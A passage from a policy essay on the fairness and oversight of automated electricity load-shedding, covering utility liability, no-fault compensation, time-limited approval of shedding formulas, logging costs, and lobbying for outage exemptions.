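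The local utilities don't have ERCOT's immunity, but under their regulated terms of service they don't owe damages for interruptions unless they were grossly negligent or intentionally did wrong. In Texas, gross negligence means knowing about an extreme risk and going ahead with conscious indifference to it. In June 2025, the state's Supreme Court dismissed claims that the utilities had intentionally created a nuisance. It also found the gross negligence claims inadequate as written, because the utilities had been following ERCOT's orders to prevent a grid collapse, but it allowed the customers to restate those claims.

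Under such rules, the family in the care home case would probably lose, because the utility's failure to update its figures was careless rather than consciously indifferent. They would have a stronger case if a log showed that someone had warned the utility about the care home and a manager had decided not to act. Good records therefore matter most where claimants must prove what a company knew. But such rules also give companies an incentive to record less, so a regulator needs to penalise missing logs separately.

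There is a reasonable argument for limiting liability for the decision to shed load. If every outage could lead to a lawsuit, an operator might hesitate to cut power in the few minutes before a collapse, and customers would pay for the damages through their bills anyway. The argument is much weaker when the failure is leaving a data file out of date for a year.

### Compensation and correction

A shared fund could pay people without making them prove fault. If each household on Flats received $20 for a four-hour cut, the total would be $100,000, or about $9 for each household in the town. Larger sums for deaths and injuries would need insurance or public money.

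The program's objective should not include the payments. Suppose the utility paid $100 per household from its own funds and added this to the dollar total that the program minimises. The score for Flats would rise from $120,000 to $620,000, and for Hill from $360,000 to $560,000. The program would now cut Hill because fewer people there would claim, even though they would suffer no less than before.

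Money doesn't correct the formula either, and corrections can be slow, as they were with the British liver scheme. A regulator could approve a load-shedding formula for a fixed period, perhaps three years, after which it would lapse unless renewed. Before renewal, the utility would rerun past shortages under the old and new versions and publish the difference for each district. This would also reveal corrections that hadn't worked.

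### The case against more procedure

All this takes money and staff time, and small utilities have little of either. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses were among those that lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcing the AI Act's high-risk rules. According to the amendment that postponed the rules, the burden of compliance was heavier than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. Those delays are a reason to finish the standards before enforcing the rules, but they don't show that the rules are too demanding.

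Keeping logs is probably the cheapest part of oversight. If a utility recorded 20 numbers per second for each of 100 feeders, a four-hour shortage would produce about 230 megabytes of data. Independent reviews cost far more, so it makes sense to reserve them for shortages that last several hours or may have killed someone.

Delay is a more serious objection. Powercor warns that if it doesn't act in time, power may be cut at transmission level, affecting more people for longer. Public hearings would be held before emergencies, not during them, but slow approval can still do harm. If every change needed six months of consultation, the program would keep using the wrong figure for the new care home all winter. The utility should be able to correct facts immediately and log the change, while changes to values, such as the $10 million, should go through the full procedure. Some changes will be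 hard to classify, and the regulator could let those take effect provisionally.

Publishing a priority list could also help an attacker. A map of the circuits that keep gas compressors running would show where a small attack could do great damage. But residents don't need that map to judge whether the cuts are fair. A utility could publish the formula, the categories of protected user and each district's hours without power. It could show the circuit diagrams and relay settings only to the regulator and the independent reviewer.

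Published categories would also invite lobbying. During California's electricity crisis in 2001, thousands of businesses applied for exemption from rotating outages. Each exemption looks harmless alone, but it lengthens outages for customers who had no part in the decision. If a utility can rotate outages across 35% of its total load and has to cut 20%, each circuit in the rotation is off for nearly 14 hours a day. Exempting another 10% of the total load raises that to more than 19 hours. Keeping the list secret wouldn't end the lobbying, because large customers already know whom to contact. A regulator could instead publish every request, along with the extra outage hours that granting it would impose on everyone else.
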